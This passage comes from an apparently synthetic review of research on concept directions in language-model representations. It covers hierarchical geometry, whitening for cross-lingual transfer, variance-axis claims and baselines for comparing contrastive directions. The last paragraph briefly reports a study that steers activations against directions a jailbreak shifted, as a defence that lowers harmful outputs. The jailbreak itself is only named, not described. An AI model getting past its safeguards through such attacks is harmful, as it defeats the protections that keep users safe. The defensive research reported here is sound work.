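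The hierarchical right angles survive in a weaker form. They passed the test with separate words, but a further piece of algebra makes that test easier than it looks. Suppose that we represent each category by the plain average of its words. If a parent consists of children with averages $m_k$ and shares $w_k$ of its words, then $m_P=\sum_k w_k m_k$ and

$$\sum_k w_k\; m_P\cdot(m_k-m_P)=m_P\cdot(m_P-m_P)=0.$$

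The dot products between the parent and its children's deviations average zero for any vectors and any inner product. Using separate words adds noise to this average, but the noise is small if the parent's words share a strong component. A pattern centred on zero therefore mainly shows that the categories are reproducible. Park and colleagues use discriminant vectors instead of plain averages, so the identity applies only roughly to their results. Still, a stricter test of the theorem would measure how far each child's deviation is from a right angle with the parent, and compare this with the same measurement for random subsets of the parent's words.

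None of this affects the theorem, which is conditional on exact feature vectors existing. Later work suggests that the hierarchy could have a simpler source in word co-occurrence. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses co-occurrence statistics to predict that successive principal components should separate a taxonomy from coarse to fine. It confirms this in word2vec vectors, extends it to language models, and concludes that hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. Principal components are always perpendicular to each other, so the informative finding is that they line up with levels of the taxonomy.

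Park and colleagues' evidence also comes only from the unembedding matrix. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method can't handle names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth", and studies hierarchies in the intermediate layers instead.

### Does the causal inner product help to transfer concepts?

If the causal inner product captures something about meaning, it should be useful beyond describing the vocabulary. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether it helps transfer a concept direction from one language to another. The usual method finds the rotation that best matches the two languages' representations. Their version whitens each language's representations with the unembedding covariance for that language's tokens, rotates, and then undoes the target's whitening. They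 scored each method by the cosine between the transferred direction and the one measured in the target language.

Their control rotates the covariance's eigenvectors at random and keeps its eigenvalues. The test covered 17 models and four language pairs, or 68 combinations:

| Method | How often it beat plain rotation | Average gain in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real whitening | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Whitening with random eigenvectors | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

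A paired test showed no difference between the two (p = 0.95). Without the random version, someone who saw whitening help in a single model might have credited the causal geometry.

Acharya and colleagues suggest that any benefit from whitening comes from damping high-variance directions, regardless of their meaning. That explanation doesn't fit the control, which damps random directions instead. Real whitening also had hardly any benefit, winning about half the time.

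Regularization limits what we can conclude about Park and colleagues' proposal. The reported comparison adds 0.1 to every eigenvalue before whitening. If most of the eigenvalues are much smaller than that, both versions come close to plain rotation, and we would expect only tiny gains. Comparing the constant with the eigenvalues would show whether this is the case.

The second is the type of vector. In Park and colleagues' scheme, unembedding rows transform by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and activations by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the unembedding covariance. Acharya and colleagues apply $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ to the concept vectors. They describe these vectors as coming from activations in their methods section, but from the unembedding matrix in an appendix. If the vectors are activation differences, the experiment used the inverse of the transformation that Park and colleagues use for activations.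 The negative result is good evidence against this procedure, but weaker evidence against the inner product itself.

### Do concepts avoid high-variance axes?

Acharya and colleagues also claim that concept directions in activations avoid the axes along which the unembedding rows vary most. They obtained 27 directions from word pairs such as male and female forms or countries and capitals. For each direction, they took the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance in order of decreasing eigenvalue and plotted the cumulative share of the direction's squared length against the cumulative share of the variance. Their Gini deviation is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal. It is negative if the direction lies mostly along low-variance axes.

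The average score over all 17 models was −0.282, and each model's score differed from zero with high significance. But zero is the wrong reference for this purpose. A direction scores zero if its squared length is spread over the axes in proportion to their variance, as it is on average for a covariance-matched direction. An isotropic direction spreads its squared length equally over the axes, so the first 10% of the axes hold 10% of its squared length but more than 10% of the variance. Its curve therefore lies below the diagonal, and its score is negative.

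The paper's appendix gives scores for random directions in the nine Qwen models. A selection:

| Model | Concept directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.356 | −0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.272 | −0.175 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.396 | −0.186 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.216 | −0.170 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.359 | −0.207 |

In the nine models, the random score is 45% to 79% of the concept score. A real difference remains in every model, but it is much smaller than the comparison with zero implies.

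In other models the difference disappears or reverses. Another of the paper's measures is the share of variance held by the highest-variance axes needed to cover half of a direction's squared length. This share is higher for directions that avoid the high-variance axes. In Llama-3.2-3B it is 0.771 for both concept and random directions. In OLMoE-1B-7B it is 0.620 for concept directions and 0.736 for random ones, so the concept directions lean towards the high-variance axes. Acharya and colleagues still count both models as supporting the claim because both have Gini deviations below zero.

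Subtracting the activations of paired words cancels whatever the words share, and this alone could remove the high-variance part. To rule this out, Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis with linear probes and SAE features. The probes in Qwen2.5-3B had a Gini deviation of −0.185 (p < $10^{-15}$), but random directions in the same model score −0.175, a difference of only 0.01. SAE features scored between −0.19 and −0.28 in three models, but the paper gives no Gini deviations for random directions in those models.

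Isotropic directions are too weak a control here because the covariance comes from the unembedding rows, while the concept directions come from activations, which may vary along quite different axes. The right comparison is with random-difference directions, averaged over as many word pairs as each concept has. Neither the main text nor the appendices include this comparison for the activations.

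In Qwen3-8B, half of a typical concept direction's squared length lies along axes that together hold at most about 0.05% of the unembedding variance. If the other half were spread like a random direction, the Gini deviation would be about −0.35, close to the measured −0.359. The excess over chance may therefore come from a handful of axes. A rogue dimension with almost no weight in the unembedding matrix would produce this pattern in the difference between almost any two activations, whether or not the words differ in a concept. It could also affect SAE features, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct the same activations.

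The corresponding claim about the vocabulary has a much better baseline. Acharya and colleagues took differences between unembedding rows for the same kinds of word pairs and compared them with 1,000 differences between the rows of random tokens. In four models, the concept differences scored between +0.05 and +0.10, and the random ones between −0.07 and −0.12. The random differences probably score below zero because the covariance estimate is uncentered, so one of its large axes likely follows the mean row, which cancels in a difference. The concept differences score above zero, so they do favour high-variance axes more than random differences do. Part of the gap could still arise because each concept direction is an average over up to 228 pairs while each random one is a single pair, and because the concept words are ordinary words while the random tokens include rare fragments. Using averages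 over random pairs of common words as the baseline would address both problems.

The paper's title comes from its further suggestion that high-variance axes encode grammar and low-variance axes encode concepts. In six of eight models, classifiers identified parts of speech better from the 10% of axes with the highest variance than from the 10% with the lowest, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 64.1% for the highest-variance axes, 62.5% for the lowest-variance axes and 60.2% for random subspaces of the same size, so even the lowest-variance axes in that model contain more grammatical information than random subspaces do.

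### Other concepts as the baseline

With enough concept directions, we can judge how similar two of them are by comparison with the similarities among all the others. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 contrastive directions for opposites such as honesty and deception. For each contrast, two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side, and the two stories in each pair shared a setting and characters.

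In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with care versus harm. Its median cosine with the other 1,035 directions is 0.163. The isotropic baseline in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.016, so more than half of the directions have a cosine with warmth at least ten standard deviations from zero. Under the empirical baseline, a cosine of 0.163 is typical and 0.943 is exceptional.

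The median depends partly on labelling, because swapping the two sides of a contrast reverses the sign of its cosines. If most contrasts name the more pleasant side first, positive cosines will be common. The typical size of a cosine avoids this problem, and the $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ rule gives it if we measure the spread of the directions from zero instead of from their mean. At a nearby layer, Scherbakov and colleagues found a participation ratio of 10.3 for the 1,036 directions, so the typical cosine is

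$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10.3}}\approx 0.31.$$

This is about 20 times the isotropic value. The strongest shared axis accounts for 24% of the squared length and separates good from bad, with trust and collaboration at one end and exploitation at the other.

Other concepts are a demanding baseline, but this set isn't neutral. The researchers chose contrasts that matter for AI safety, and many of them overlap in meaning. Two concepts with a cosine of 0.3 are ordinary within this set but may still be related through the good-versus-bad axis. The baseline tests whether a pair is more similar than most pairs in the collection, so the result depends on which concepts the collection includes.

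Scherbakov and colleagues use a separate test to decide whether two very similar directions are really different, or just two noisy estimates of the same one:

1. Split each concept's stories into two halves and compute a direction from each.
2. Use the cosine between the halves to measure noise, and correct it for the larger size of the full sample.
3. Measure the cosine with the nearest other concept across halves, so that the two directions don't share sampling noise.
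4. Convert both cosines to sines, which measure separation, and divide the separation between concepts by the noise.

The two halves of a concept typically had a cosine of 0.995. By the formula for averaged differences, doubling the sample would raise this to about 0.9975, a sine of 0.07. Warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, a sine of 0.33, which is nearly five times as large, so they are distinguishable if their noise is typical. The ratio exceeded 2.4 for every concept in all three models tested.

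The correction matters more in small studies, because noise in separate samples pulls the measured cosine towards zero. With eight stories per side, two estimates of the same concept had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the cosines between repeat estimates of the first and second concepts, the measured cosine between the two concepts is about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$ times the true one. Two concepts with a true cosine of 0.943 would then have a measured cosine of about 0.4.

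Splitting the stories at random measures sampling noise but not systematic effects, since both halves contain stories from both writing models. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions computed from one writing model's stories with directions from the other's, the median cosine in Qwen3-8B was 0.87. Changing the writing model therefore typically shifted a concept's direction by more than the distance between warmth and empathy. Those two directions might shift together and so remain distinct, but checking that requires measuring the cosine between them across writing models.

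Presenting the same stories to the model in a different prompt format shifts all the concept directions slightly. Scherbakov and colleagues report that ten principal components account for 71 to 75% of these shifts, compared with 0.2 to 0.3% for isotropic shifts. But six components already account for 64% of the concept directions themselves, so the shifts are hardly more concentrated than the directions. Most of the contrast with the isotropic figure reflects how concentrated everything in this set of concepts is.

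For steering, the study returned to Gaussian controls. It selected the five concept directions along which a jailbreak had moved the activations most, and steered the activations the opposite way. In Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness score of the answers fell from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 for three random directions of the same length. The other thousand or so concept directions, which the researchers had already computed, would have made a stricter control because activations also vary along them.
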